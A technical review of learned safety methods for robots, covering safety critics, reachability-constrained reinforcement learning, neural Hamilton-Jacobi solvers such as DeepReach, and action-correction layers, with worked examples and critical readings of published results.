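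Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom, training each critic for 2,000 gradient steps. The table shows how often each critic labelled a state safe but the robot's policy then failed from it.

| Target | Flat ground | Rough ground | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, discounted | 49.3% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| 2 steps on average | 31.9% | 45.5% | 48.0% |
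| 20 steps on average | 0.4% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 100 steps on average | 0.2% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Complete recorded outcome | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the one-step critic's errors to information spreading slowly, since each update carries a failure back only one step. But the discount could be partly responsible. Their target with n fixed at 1 has the same expected value as the discounted target with γ = δ, and it did about as badly, with errors of 47% to 60%. A run with many more gradient steps would help separate the two causes.

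Longer targets work best for a fixed policy, because the recorded margins result from the actions the robot took, and a newer policy might act differently. Chen and colleagues evaluate only fixed policies. They suggest also using their targets to train policies, but do not test this.

### Learning without a discount

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, drop the discount and the margin. Their critic b(s, a) is 1 if failure is unavoidable after action a and 0 otherwise. With i(s) = 1 in failed states and 0 elsewhere, it satisfies

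b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s))·min over a′ of b(s′, a′).

The equation has several solutions, one of which labels everything unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that in any other solution, the states labelled safe form a control-invariant set that avoids failure, and that no action leads into this set from outside. A solution can therefore miss safe states, for example by labelling one of two unconnected rooms unsafe, but it never labels an unsafe state safe.

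To keep the network from settling on the all-unsafe solution, the user supplies some state-action pairs known to be safe. The agent then chooses at random among the actions the critic labels safe. Every ten episodes, the program uses the equation to label the recorded transitions and trains the network until it reproduces every label. It repeats these two steps until the labels stop changing.

One experiment compared the binary critic with a discounted critic (γ = 0.9999) on a pendulum with five possible torques, where falling past the horizontal counted as failure. The binary critic had fewer failures during training and an almost perfect safety rate afterwards. The discounted critic reached a 100% safety rate only with high thresholds, which left the agent fewer actions to choose from.

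The comparison of training failures may be unfair. The appendix gives the discounted critic an exploration factor that falls only from 0.95 to 0.57. If this is the share of random actions, it could explain many of the extra failures. The theorem requires the equation to hold at every state, but the program checks it only on recorded transitions. The method also needs a short list of actions, which a humanoid does not have.

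### Worst margin or total cost

A critic of expected total cost adds up the costs of violations instead of finding the smallest margin. Its target is c + γ·Q(s′, a′), where c is the cost of the current step. Unlike the undiscounted worst-margin target, this one defines a contraction.

The discounted total cost also handles distant failures better than the discounted margin does. If a failure costs 1, its discounted cost 100 steps earlier is 0.37 with γ = 0.99, while a safe state has a cost of exactly 0. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the total is zero if and only if the policy stays safe forever. However, a network never outputs exactly zero, and if its errors are around 0.05, its output can't distinguish a failure 299 steps away from no failure.

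The main drawback is that the cost does not record near misses. A cart that stops 0.02 before the end of the track has the same cost, 0, as one that never leaves the middle. A worst-margin critic learns how close each cart came to the end.

The two critics can also rank unavoidable violations differently. Suppose one action leads to a violation of 0.1 for ten steps, and another to a violation of 0.5 for one step. If the cost equals the depth of the violation, the undiscounted totals are 1 and 0.5. A total-cost critic therefore ranks the second action higher, while a worst-margin critic ranks the first higher because its deepest violation is smaller. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* favours the total because it reflects both the size and the frequency of violations. Minimising the total also encourages a quick return to safety, whereas the worst margin stays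 the same however long the agent remains outside the limits.

Some safety critics use rewards for staying safe and a penalty for failing. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) points out that discounting shrinks a fixed penalty when the failure is far away. Suppose the penalty is 10 and γ = 0.99. A state that earns 0.9 per step and fails after 100 steps has a value of about 53, which is higher than the value of 50 for a state that safely earns 0.5 per step forever.

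Sue and colleagues therefore make the penalty for a failure at time t grow with t, setting it to 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)). Discounted back to the start of the episode, the penalty is always 100 in this example, which outweighs any rewards collected before the failure. But before discounting, it rises from 100 at the start to 746 after 200 steps, so the network has to fit a wide range of values. The network also needs the time as an extra input, and episodes must have a maximum length.

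Worst-margin critics are also less reliable when the dynamics are random. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* uses the average of the possible next values in this case. If the next state has a value of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and −0.5 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.4, so the action looks safe although it leads to failure one time in ten. For random dynamics, *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) instead maximises the long-run rate at which the agent survives, but its method is for finite sets of states.

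### Reachability constrained reinforcement learning

A policy trained on a safety critic alone only avoids danger. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of using the critic as a constraint on a policy that also has a task. The policy maximises reward, subject to the safety value being at least 0 at every starting state where this is possible.

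Yu and colleagues enforce the safety constraint with a weight for each state, which a separate network outputs. The weight grows in states where the policy's safety value is negative, so safety counts for more in the policy's next update. In a state from which no policy can stay safe, the weight would grow without limit, so they cap it.

On a system like the cart, the learned safe set closely matched the result of a grid solver. In the next test, a simulated quadrotor with six state dimensions and two thrusts had to keep its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5 while following a circle that extended beyond these limits. Over five training runs, the policy learned to stay within the limits and follow the circle closely where it could. A policy trained with a hand-designed barrier function also avoided violations, but it only flew horizontally.

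Yu and colleagues also used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots use distance sensors to steer around obstacles. Two tasks had 76 observation dimensions, and the third had 112 observation dimensions and 12 action dimensions. Their method kept violations lowest and earned rewards similar to or higher than those of the other constrained methods.

Their convergence proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, and they acknowledge that the method is meant to achieve safety after training, not during it. It explores the border of the safe set, which causes more violations early on. Zhang and colleagues later ran it on the cart and found that the results varied widely between training runs. They suspect this is because changes to the policy alter the optimization problem for the weights, and vice versa.

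### FAITH: separate networks for safety and the task

Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict by training the task policy on reward alone. Their method, FAITH, also trains a worst-margin critic and a backup actor from the replay buffer. Another network corrects the task policy's actions when the critic rates them unsafe.

On the cart, the reward encourages the agent to move towards points beyond the ends of the track. FAITH had no violations from starting states where failure was avoidable, and its return of −220.6 was close to the exact solution's −219.4. In Safety Gym's Car-Circle task, it had no violations in any of three training runs, while every other method had some.

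The main test was the humanoid with 29 joints, which had to keep its whole body out of protected regions. It walked in both tasks and was pushed at the start of one. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a hand-designed barrier function that treats the robot as a point with a freely adjustable velocity. A higher gain makes the barrier more permissive.

| Controller | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Push: safe episodes | Push: return |
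|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety correction | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Barrier, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Barrier, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Barrier, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

FAITH gives the best combination of safety and return in walking, but the simple barrier comes close. At almost the same return, the barrier with gain 1 failed in about 12 of 4,096 episodes, while FAITH failed in about two. In the push task, FAITH's lead over the best barrier is 0.93 percentage points, which could be due to chance if the two sets of episodes were independent. FAITH's return is lower in this task because the robot sometimes falls away from the protected region instead of keeping its balance, and a fall does not count as unsafe.

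Zhang and colleagues say their method has no formal guarantee because of the discount, the learning errors and the limited weight given to safety when training the correcting network. They tested only flat regions extended upwards and did not measure the force of impacts or injuries to people. They demonstrated the method on a real robot but reported no failure statistics for it.

### JointSAC: capping reward with the safety value

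*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* combines reward and safety in one value. Leaving out the disturbance, and with r as the reward, its recursion is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)·min{ r, g(s) } + γ·min{ r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), Q_safe(s, a) }.

Q_safe is the safety value of the current policy, and a separate critic learns it at a faster rate. Rewards are never negative, so a safe action can have a high value. An action that leads to failure has a negative Q_safe, which caps its value no matter how much reward it would earn.

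The cap must not cut off the rewards of safe actions, so the user multiplies the margin by a large constant K. If rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.99 and every policy under consideration keeps its safety value at 0.1 or more, the theorem requires K to be at least 1,010. If some of these policies come arbitrarily close to the border, no finite K guarantees the optimal return. In practice, the user has to raise K as high as possible while keeping training stable.

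The neural version, JointSAC, also trains an adversary that disturbs the robot. The paper reports tests in 11 simulated environments, with five training runs each and 300 test episodes per run. Hopper, Walker and Ant also appeared in KBSE's tests, where they had 11 to 27 state dimensions. The table gives the return and average cost per episode in five of the environments. The safety filter switches to a safe policy when necessary, and PPO-Lag limits the expected total cost.

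| Environment | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267; cost 0.03 | 1,170; cost 0.00 | 1,074; cost 0.97 |
| Walker | 2,870; cost 0.00 | 973; cost 0.00 | 3,963; cost 0.25 |
| Ant, speed limit | 941; cost 0.00 | 674; cost 0.05 | 113; cost 0.89 |
| Half-cheetah, speed limit | 1,783; cost 0.00 | 986; cost 0.01 | 2,214; cost 152.87 |
| Walker, speed limit | 1,842; cost 0.01 | 547; cost 0.35 | 1,583; cost 1.56 |

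JointSAC earned more reward than the safety filter in ten of the 11 environments, and its highest average cost was 0.03. But costs varied between training runs, so a user who trains a single critic could get a much higher cost than the average. On the Hopper, the five runs had a mean cost of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.08, which is possible only if nearly all the cost came from one run. That run would have had an average cost of about 0.17 per episode. The half-cheetah's cost of 152.87 with PPO-Lag also came almost entirely from one run.

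The proofs cover finite sets of states, and according to the paper, the guarantee does not hold for neural networks. The method also needs a continuous margin and complete information about the state, which a robot outside a simulator rarely has.

### Why critics become too optimistic

The maximum in the target favours actions whose values the critic overestimates. Suppose ten candidate actions in a lost state all have a true value of −0.1, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the ten predictions averages +0.05, so the state looks safe. With 100 candidates, the average rises to +0.15. Later updates use this value as a target and carry the error back to earlier states.

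The same bias makes cost critics underestimate costs, because their targets use the lowest predicted cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) found that several methods consistently and significantly underestimated costs during training. Their policies then chose high-reward actions that violated the constraint. The paper adds an intrinsic cost to the environment's cost, which raises the estimates in high-cost regions.

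Another remedy is to train several critics and use the lowest prediction for each action. With two independent critics, the average in the ten-action example falls from +0.05 to about −0.03, so the state is correctly labeled unsafe. Critics that learn from the same data tend to make similar errors, so the benefit is smaller in practice. Zhang and colleagues recommend such ensembles and also require predictions to exceed a small error margin.

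The user can detect this bias by running the policy from many states and comparing the smallest margin in each run with the critic's prediction. If the predictions are usually higher, the critic is too optimistic. A low training loss does not rule out this optimism, because the targets contain the same error.

### Rare failures and unfamiliar states

Good policies rarely fail, so they collect little data about danger. If one stored transition in 10,000 leads to a failure, only about one in 40 batches of 256 contains such a transition. The critic can then reach a low average error while misjudging most of the border between safe and unsafe states. When this happens, the policy does well from ordinary starting states but fails when a test begins close to the limits.

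Zhang and colleagues keep old failures in the replay buffer. The user can also provoke new ones, as Chen and colleagues do by disturbing the robot at the start of every episode to push it towards unsafe states. An agent that cannot collect new data depends on the failures already in the records. For this case, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) uses a model to generate cost signals that the records lack.

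The critic's predictions also become unreliable when the policy reaches states or takes actions that are missing from the buffer. This is a particular problem for FAITH's backup actor, because the targets depend on its actions but the agent normally follows the task policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the backup actor control the agent for parts of some training episodes. Without these episodes, safety on Car-Circle fell from 100% to 97.7%.

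On the cart, the same change lowered the average safety rate from 100% to 83.9%, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points over three training runs. These figures are consistent with two runs at 100% and one at about 52%, so large differences between runs with identical settings are another warning sign. For the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues also penalised backup actions that differed from those in the buffer, but do not report how much this helped.

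Moving from simulation to a real robot can be an even larger change. Chen and colleagues' best critic on flat ground in simulation missed 0.2% of the states that led to failure, but it missed 20.3% on recordings from the real humanoid. A version with an average target of two steps was far worse in simulation but missed 18.8% on the real recordings. Chen and colleagues suggest that long targets rely on predictable motion, while real sensor readings are noisy.

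Learning a critic from experience therefore usually requires failures, real or simulated. Near misses help a worst-margin critic, but without examples from beyond the border, it must extrapolate to estimate where the safety value turns negative. Even Castellano and colleagues' agent, which starts with known safe data and avoids actions labelled unsafe, finds the border partly by failing. For a robot that must not fail, those failures have to come from a simulator, whose errors carry over to the critic. A user who can write down the dynamics can instead train the network on the reachability equation itself, without collecting transitions.

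## Solving the reachability equation with a neural network

The network learns to satisfy the same Hamilton-Jacobi equation that grid solvers use, but at randomly sampled states instead of at every grid point.

### The equation in plain terms

Here the safety value V(s, t) covers only the time from t to a fixed end time T. As before, F(s, a) is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V is the slope of V along each coordinate. The equation is

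min{ ∂V/∂t + max over a of ∇V·F(s, a), g(s) − V(s, t) } = 0, with V(s, T) = g(s).

The first term is the rate at which V changes along the agent's best path, and the second is the gap between the current margin g and V. Neither term may be negative, and at least one must be zero. V stays constant until the worst moment if that moment is still ahead, and equals g if the worst moment is now. Any disturbance is set to its worst case in the first term, as it is in the recursion.

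For the cart at (0.5, 0.9), with enough time left to stop, the slope of V is (−1, −0.9). The cart's motion lowers V at a rate of 0.9 and full braking raises it at the same rate, so the first term is 0. The second term is g − V = 0.5 − 0.095 = 0.405, and the equation holds. If a network outputs the margin g instead of V, its slope is (−1, 0), so the first term is −0.9 and the second is 0. The left-hand side, called the residual, is then −0.9. A negative residual means that the network's value falls even along the best path, so the network is too optimistic there.

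If the end time T is too short, V can label a state safe even though failure is unavoidable. For example, the cart at (0.5, 1.1) runs off the track after 0.64 time units even under full braking, but with T = 0.5 the correct solution to the equation is V = 0.075, which labels the state safe. The user therefore has to extend T until V stops changing. Most of the tests below use 1 or 1.2 seconds.

### DeepReach step by step

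Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, trained a network with three layers of 512 units that takes a state and a time and outputs V. In their basic test, training goes as follows:

1. For 10,000 steps, the program trains the network only at time T, until it reproduces g. This rules out the constant solutions that the safety recursion also has.
2. The program then draws 65,000 random states per step, with times from a window that ends at T.
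3. It computes the slopes of the network by automatic differentiation, finds the best action from them and calculates the residual. For control-affine systems, this takes a formula instead of a search.
4. A gradient step reduces the average size of the residual, plus a weighted penalty for missing g at time T.
5. Over 100,000 steps, the program widens the window until it reaches back to time 0. The network thus learns the late times first, and the earlier ones depend on them.

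The loss consists largely of slopes, so the network's activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its input, needs to represent slopes well. The common ReLU function makes the network piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each piece and jumps between pieces. The derivative of a sine is another sine, so a sine network can represent slopes as smoothly as values. Bansal and Tomlin compared sine with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, using five random initialisations each, and found that the other three had errors about ten times as large. Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, also obtained good results with swish, a smoothed relative of ReLU.

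### The nine- and ten-dimensional experiments

Bansal and Tomlin ran DeepReach on four problems. The last column divides the training time by the number of steps.

| Problem | Dimensions | Steps | Training time | Mean squared error | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative position | 3 | 110,000 | 16 h | 0.00019 | 0.52 |
| Two vehicles, separate positions | 6 | 110,000 | 17 h | 0.00021 | 0.56 |
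| Three vehicles | 9 | 160,000 | 20 h | not reported | 0.45 |
| Narrow passage | 10 | 160,000 | 25 h | not reported | 0.56 |

In three dimensions, the typical error is about 0.014 metres, against a collision distance of 0.25 metres. The network mislabelled 0.43% of the volume.

In the nine-dimensional problem, a pursuer tries to make two evaders collide with it or with each other. The usual shortcut solves each pair of vehicles separately and combines the unsafe sets, but it misses positions from which an evader can escape the pursuer only by hitting the other evader. DeepReach found a region of such positions. The evaders collided when the pursuer started inside this region and narrowly escaped when the pursuer started just outside it.

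These two runs are weak evidence that the region is correct. A simulation based on the pairwise solution produced no collision from the same starting state inside the region. Bansal and Tomlin attribute the difference to the three-way interaction, but poor controls for the evaders from the network could also explain it.

In the narrow-passage problem, a car must use the oncoming lane to get around a stranded vehicle while another car approaches. Each moving car has five state dimensions. The cars collided when they followed their planned routes. With the learned controller, the oncoming car swerved towards the kerb, the other took a tighter turn, and both reached their targets. When the oncoming car started closer to the centre line, the same network produced a sharper swerve without retraining. The test compared the controller only with the planned routes, not with another solver.

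### Does the cost follow the dimension?

Bansal and Tomlin say that the computational resources DeepReach needs scale with the complexity of the reachable set, roughly how intricate its border is, rather than directly with the dimension. Their training times seem to support this. Training took 16 hours in three dimensions and 25 hours in ten, while a grid with 101 values per axis would grow by a factor of 10¹⁴.

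But the researchers chose the number of steps, and each step took about half a second in every problem. The times show that a step remains fast in ten dimensions, but not how many steps are needed to reach a given accuracy. Only the errors could show that, and they are available for just two problems, which are the same pursuit in different coordinates.

The samples also become sparser as the dimension grows. The main training phase draws 6.5 billion of them, equivalent to a grid over states and times with 284 values per axis in the three-dimensional problem, but only eight in the ten-dimensional one. Unlike an agent that learns by exploring, the program has access to g and F everywhere, so it doesn't lack data, but it still checks the equation in only a tiny part of the space. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, but they suspect that many common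 robots have value functions with a simple, low-dimensional structure.

Later work supports that more modest view. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) reports 2.8 hours for a 40-dimensional system, 3.0 hours for a 13-dimensional quadrotor and 5.0 hours for a seven-dimensional race car. The car has the fewest dimensions, but its dynamics switch between two modes and its track has a complicated shape.

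The 40-dimensional system is a favourable case because one "publisher" state influences 39 "subscriber" states that do not influence one another. Like the ten carts, the problem splits into small parts that can be solved exactly. Even so, ordinary residual training with uniformly drawn samples failed in Park and Tu's tests. In all three runs, the states labelled safe had essentially no overlap with those from which the learned controller succeeded. Dimension therefore still matters, because it affects how many samples land where they are useful.

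### What the convergence theorem covers

In *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Hofgard (2024) proved that some network can make the loss as small as desired. He also proved that if the loss of a sequence of networks goes to zero, their values converge uniformly to the true V, meaning the largest error also goes to zero. This holds for any training algorithm.

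The loss in the theorem is the largest violation anywhere, while DeepReach minimises an average over samples. If the residual is −1 in 1% of the sampled states and times and zero elsewhere, its average size is 0.01, but a path that spends 0.2 seconds in the region where it is −1 can build up an error of 0.2. The theorem also gives no convergence rate, so it does not bound the error when training stops at a loss above zero.

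The theorem also requires V to be smooth, so strictly it covers neither the cart nor Hofgard's own test problem. The cart's V has kinks. The margin in Hofgard's problem is the distance between two aircraft minus a constant, which has a kink where the distance is zero.

Hofgard took a network that had trained for about 16 hours and trained it for about five more minutes, penalising the largest sampled violation. This noticeably improved its estimate of the unsafe set for aircraft flying head-on, where the original network had done poorly.

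### Building in what is already known

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, removed the penalty at time T by changing the output of the network. In the form that later papers use,

V(s, t) = g(s) + (T − t)·N(s, t),

where N is the raw network output. At t = T the second part vanishes, so V equals g whatever the network does. Park and Tu subtract a quantity that is never negative instead, which also ensures that V never exceeds g.

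Having the exact boundary condition does not solve the main difficulty. For a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling, Feng and colleagues' baseline had the exact boundary condition but still converged to a physically impossible solution, with a mean squared error of 7.81.

Feng and colleagues therefore train the network on both the residual and approximate values of V from model predictive control, which plans by simulating candidate action sequences. For each selected state, the program simulates 100 random sequences, keeps the one with the largest minimum margin, and repeats the search around it ten times. Apart from time-step errors, the minimum margin it finds cannot exceed the true V, which is the minimum margin of the best possible sequence. The program recomputes these approximate values as the time window widens. The last phase of training gives extra weight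 to false-safe errors.

On the drone, the error fell to 0.009. On the quadrotor, sampling could verify a safe set covering 94% of the state space when the network was trained on both the residual and labels, 71% with the residual alone, and 43% with 15 million labels alone. The labels give the network target values at individual states, and the equation constrains its values between those states.

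### Choosing better samples

Park and Tu's method, Steer2Reach, does not need such labels. It simulates paths under the actions and disturbances that are best according to the current network, adds noise, and measures the residual along those paths. On the 40-dimensional system, its relative error was 0.10, compared with 0.57 for the method guided by model predictive control. In another test with up to 500 dimensions, its error grew much more slowly than that of uniform sampling.

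It did much worse on the race car, where the overlap between predicted and actual safe sets was 74%, compared to 96% with guidance. Park and Tu suspect that small time-step errors throw the simulated car off course, so the samples land in the wrong places.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, avoid the residual and its slopes during training. They divide the horizon into slices of length Δ and work backwards from T, solving

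V(s, t) = min{ g(s), (1 − β)·V(s, t + Δ) + β·max over a of V(s + δ·F(s, a), t) }.

Here δ is a short step in time, and β = Δ/(Δ + δ). The later slice is already known and β is below 1, so the update is a contraction without a discount factor. The exact solution of this scheme provably converges to the true V as both steps shrink, even if V has kinks.

The neural version has a weaker guarantee. With β = 0.9 and an error of up to 0.01 in each update, the general bound that Lee and colleagues quote allows a final error of 1.8 for a single slice.

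### Bounding the residual everywhere

A bound on the residual at every state does give a bound on V. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, show that if the network misses g at time T by at most ε₁ and the residual never exceeds ε₂ in size, then

|V_network(s, t) − V(s, t)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂·(T − t).

With ε₁ = 0, ε₂ = 0.05 and one second left, every state with a predicted value above 0.05 is safe within the horizon. A solver establishes ε₂ by checking whole regions instead of samples. If it finds a violation, the program trains the network further around that point and checks again. If it finds none, the result is a formal proof for the model, but the published case study has only two dimensions, and no algorithm can decide such questions in general.

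*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) makes errors fall on the cautious side. Its loss pushes the network towards a solution whose value rises at a rate of at least ε along the best path, except that V may not exceed g. An additional term keeps the network from classifying every state as unsafe. The exact solution of this modified equation lies below the true V by at most ε times the remaining time, so it has no false-safe states. A trained network only approximates this solution, and correcting for the remaining violations requires a bound that holds everywhere, which samples can only estimate.

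The margin ε also protects against errors in the model. For the cart at (0.5, 0.9), an outside push of 0.2 changes the first term of the equation by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so ε would have to be at least 0.18. Over one time unit, the value could fall by up to 0.18, although the push actually lowers it by only about 0.1.

The table shows the largest system in each paper's tests.

| Method | Dimensions | Error or result | Guarantee |
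|---|---|---|---|
| Exact boundary condition only, in tests by Feng and colleagues | 40 | Mean squared error 11.27; 38% of the true set recovered | Probabilistic, after sampling |
| Guidance from model predictive control, Feng and colleagues | 40 | Mean squared error 0.0062; 97% of the true set recovered | Probabilistic, after sampling |
| Steer2Reach, Park and Tu | 500 | Relative error 0.10 at 40 dimensions | None |
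| Contract2Reach, Lee and colleagues | 40 | False-safe rates comparable to residual training, with a more accurate border | Convergence of the exact scheme |
| CARe, Solanki and colleagues | 2 | At most ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) | Formal, for the model |
| ConDR, Givens and colleagues | 13 | Fewest false-safe states and collisions of three methods | Exact solution is cautious; sampled bound for the network |

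The smallest system therefore has the strongest guarantee, and both systems with more than 13 dimensions are versions of the publisher-subscriber problem. The probabilistic guarantees come from using samples to correct a network after training, as Lin and Bansal (2022) did for DeepReach in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*.

### When to prefer this to a critic

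Residual training suits a system whose equations and margin the user can write down for every state in the region of interest, especially if the best action follows directly from the slope of V. It needs no examples of failure and can include a worst-case disturbance. It also has no discount factor, so a failure near the end of the horizon keeps its full weight.

A critic is the better choice if the user has only a simulator or recordings. It also suits robots that make and break contact with the ground, because abrupt changes in the dynamics make the equation hard to fit. Both reasons apply to a humanoid. Critic training concentrates on the states the policy visits, while residual training usually covers a whole box of states, many of which the robot will never enter.

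### How a bad solution shows

A low training loss does not guarantee a correct value function, as the drone example shows. One common failure is that the network's output never moves away from g, as happened with Feng and colleagues' baseline on the race car. If V(s, 0) matches g(s) even for states heading straight at an obstacle, the network has learned nothing about the dynamics. A value that rises as the horizon gets longer is also wrong, because extending a trajectory can lower the minimum of g along it but never raise it.

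The size of the safe set can be misleading. In the quadrotor problem, only 3.1% of the states are collisions, so a network that returned g unchanged would label the other 96.9% safe. The best controller in Park and Tu's tests stayed safe from 94.6% of states. The two sets would overlap by about 98%, and nearly all the states that matter would be in the remaining 2%. Lee and colleagues also found errors at the border that did not show up in volume measures. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which describes another sampling-based solver, recommends reporting a band of undetermined states around the border instead of an average error.

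As with a critic, the most direct test is to compare the predicted V with the smallest margin in simulated runs, here starting just inside the predicted safe set. Results can vary between training runs as much as they did for critics. On the drone, plain residual training averaged 83% overlap over three runs, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points.

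## Finding a safe action in a continuous action space

An agent with an exact safety value still has to search for a safe action. The recursion takes a maximum over actions at every state, and the agent must find an action with V(f(s, a)) ≥ 0 before each step. The simulated humanoid in KBSE's tests has 17 action dimensions, so dividing each into ten levels gives 10¹⁷ combinations. Trying them all for a single state would take about three years at a billion evaluations per second.

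When the agent is running, it can take any safe action, preferably one that helps with its task. Computing V recursively requires the safest action, and if the search misses it, the computed value is too low. For control-affine systems, the gradient of V gives this action directly, as in DeepReach. Agents in other systems need a different substitute for the search, and so does any agent meant to stay close to the action its task policy chose.

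### A quadrotor with 5,000 actions

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) reached the limit of listing actions with a simulated quadrotor. Their agents choose a command and how long to hold it, while a run-time assurance layer overrides choices it predicts to be unsafe. For a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a planar quadrotor, they used lists of 168 to 792 actions and a deep Q-network (DQN), which has one output for each listed action.

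The full quadrotor has 12 state dimensions and four inputs. Eight holding times and five levels per input make 8 × 5⁴ = 5,000 combinations, which matches the size of Haroon and colleagues' list. They say this leaves DQN with under 0.5 samples per action. That figure can't be an average over a training run as long as those for the smaller systems, because a million steps would give 200 samples per action. Still, 200 samples are few when spread over a 12-dimensional state space.

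They switched to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm whose policy network outputs continuous numbers. The trained policy held its commands for 0.302 seconds on average, close to the maximum of 0.32, and never triggered the override in the reported tests. They did not train DQN on this quadrotor, so their argument for switching is based on the number of actions. On the smaller systems, SAC held its commands longer than DQN only on the planar quadrotor.

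### A network that outputs the action

A policy network trained to maximise the safety value, such as FAITH's backup actor, replaces the search with a single pass through the network. Each training step calculates the gradient of the critic's prediction Q(s, a) with respect to the action, then adjusts the actor's parameters so that its action has a higher predicted value. Computation grows slowly with the number of joints, but an actor that only follows the gradient can stop at a local maximum.

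Suppose a car has to pass a parked van on a road that runs from −0.5 to 1 across its width. The van covers the positions from −0.4 to 0.2, and the car extends 0.1 to each side of its centre. The action is the position of the car's centre as it passes. The best position in the right-hand gap is 0.6, which leaves a margin of 0.3 on each side. The left-hand gap is narrower than the car, so even its best position, −0.45, has a margin of −0.05.

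If the actor's first output is −0.2, the nearest edge of the van is on the left, so moving left raises the margin. Training then moves the output to −0.45, where it stops. The critic's target becomes −0.05, which makes a safe state appear unsafe. An agent that follows this actor also hits the van, even though it has plenty of room on the right.

To check whether the actor is stuck, the user can score a few hundred random actions in states that the critic labels lost. If one scores well above the actor's output and a simulation confirms that it is safe, the actor is stuck. Using several actors with different starting parameters makes this less likely, but choosing the highest-scoring output also increases critic overestimation.

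### A linear correction in closed form

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, avoided the search by assuming that the action changes the margin linearly. With the sign convention used here, their model is

g(s′) ≈ g(s) + b(s)·a.

A small network outputs the vector b(s), which has one number for each action component. b(s) can depend on the state in a complicated way, since only the dependence on the action has to be linear.

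If the task policy requests a₀, the agent looks for the closest action that keeps the predicted margin at 0 or above:

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to g(s) + b·a ≥ 0.

If a₀ already meets the constraint, the agent keeps it. Otherwise the closest allowed action lies on the border, where g(s) + b·a = 0. The shortest way to the border is perpendicular to it, along b, so a = a₀ + λb for some positive λ. Inserting this into the border equation gives g(s) + b·a₀ + λ‖b‖² = 0. Solving for λ, and setting it to 0 when no correction is necessary, gives

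a = a₀ + λb, with λ = max{ 0, −(g(s) + b·a₀)/‖b‖² }.

No allowed action is closer to a₀ than the corrected action. Every allowed action a satisfies b·(a − a₀) ≥ λ‖b‖², and a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so ‖a − a₀‖ is at least λ‖b‖, which is the length of the correction.

For example, if g(s) = 0.1, b = (−0.3, −0.4) and a₀ = (1, 0), the predicted next margin is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the action needs correcting. Since ‖b‖² = 0.25, λ is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the corrected action is (1, 0) + 0.8·(−0.3, −0.4) = (0.76, −0.32). Its predicted margin is 0.1 − 0.228 + 0.128 = 0. The second component changes more because it has a stronger effect on the margin.

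Under this model, an action of zero leaves the margin unchanged. That is reasonable if the action sets a velocity, but not if it sets a force. For the cart with steps of 0.1 time units, an acceleration a changes the next position by only 0.005a, while the existing velocity can change it by much more. A model fitted to random accelerations that average zero therefore gives b ≈ −0.005 on the right-hand side of the track. At (0.95, 1.1) it predicts a margin of at least 0.045 after any action, so it corrects nothing and the cart runs off the track at about p = 1.06.

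Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to systems in which actions have short-lived effects, and they start correcting within a buffer before the real limit. In their spaceship tasks, this buffer was 0.05 wide. With a buffer of that width on its track, the cart can stop before the limit only from speeds up to about 0.32, even if it brakes fully from the buffer's edge.

Linearising the safety value instead of the margin accounts for the delay. From (0.5, 0.9), the cart's exact safety value after one step is 0.005 − 0.095a − 0.005a². Linearising drops the squared term, and the correction then changes a requested action of a = 1 to a = 0.053. The exact safety value at that action is −0.00001, so the cart ends up just past the border. A small buffer would cover this error, but the dropped term grows with the square of the action. It is 0.005 at a = 1 and would be 0.5 at a = 10.

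Dalal and colleagues fitted their model to 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They then trained agents to move a ball in one or three dimensions by setting its velocity, and to steer a spaceship with two thrusters through a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. With the correction, none of the ten runs per task had any violations. When they instead penalized agents for being near the boundaries, a significant share of episodes still ended in violations at all six margin widths they tried. The spaceship learned to reach its target only with the correction, because otherwise violations kept ending its episodes early.

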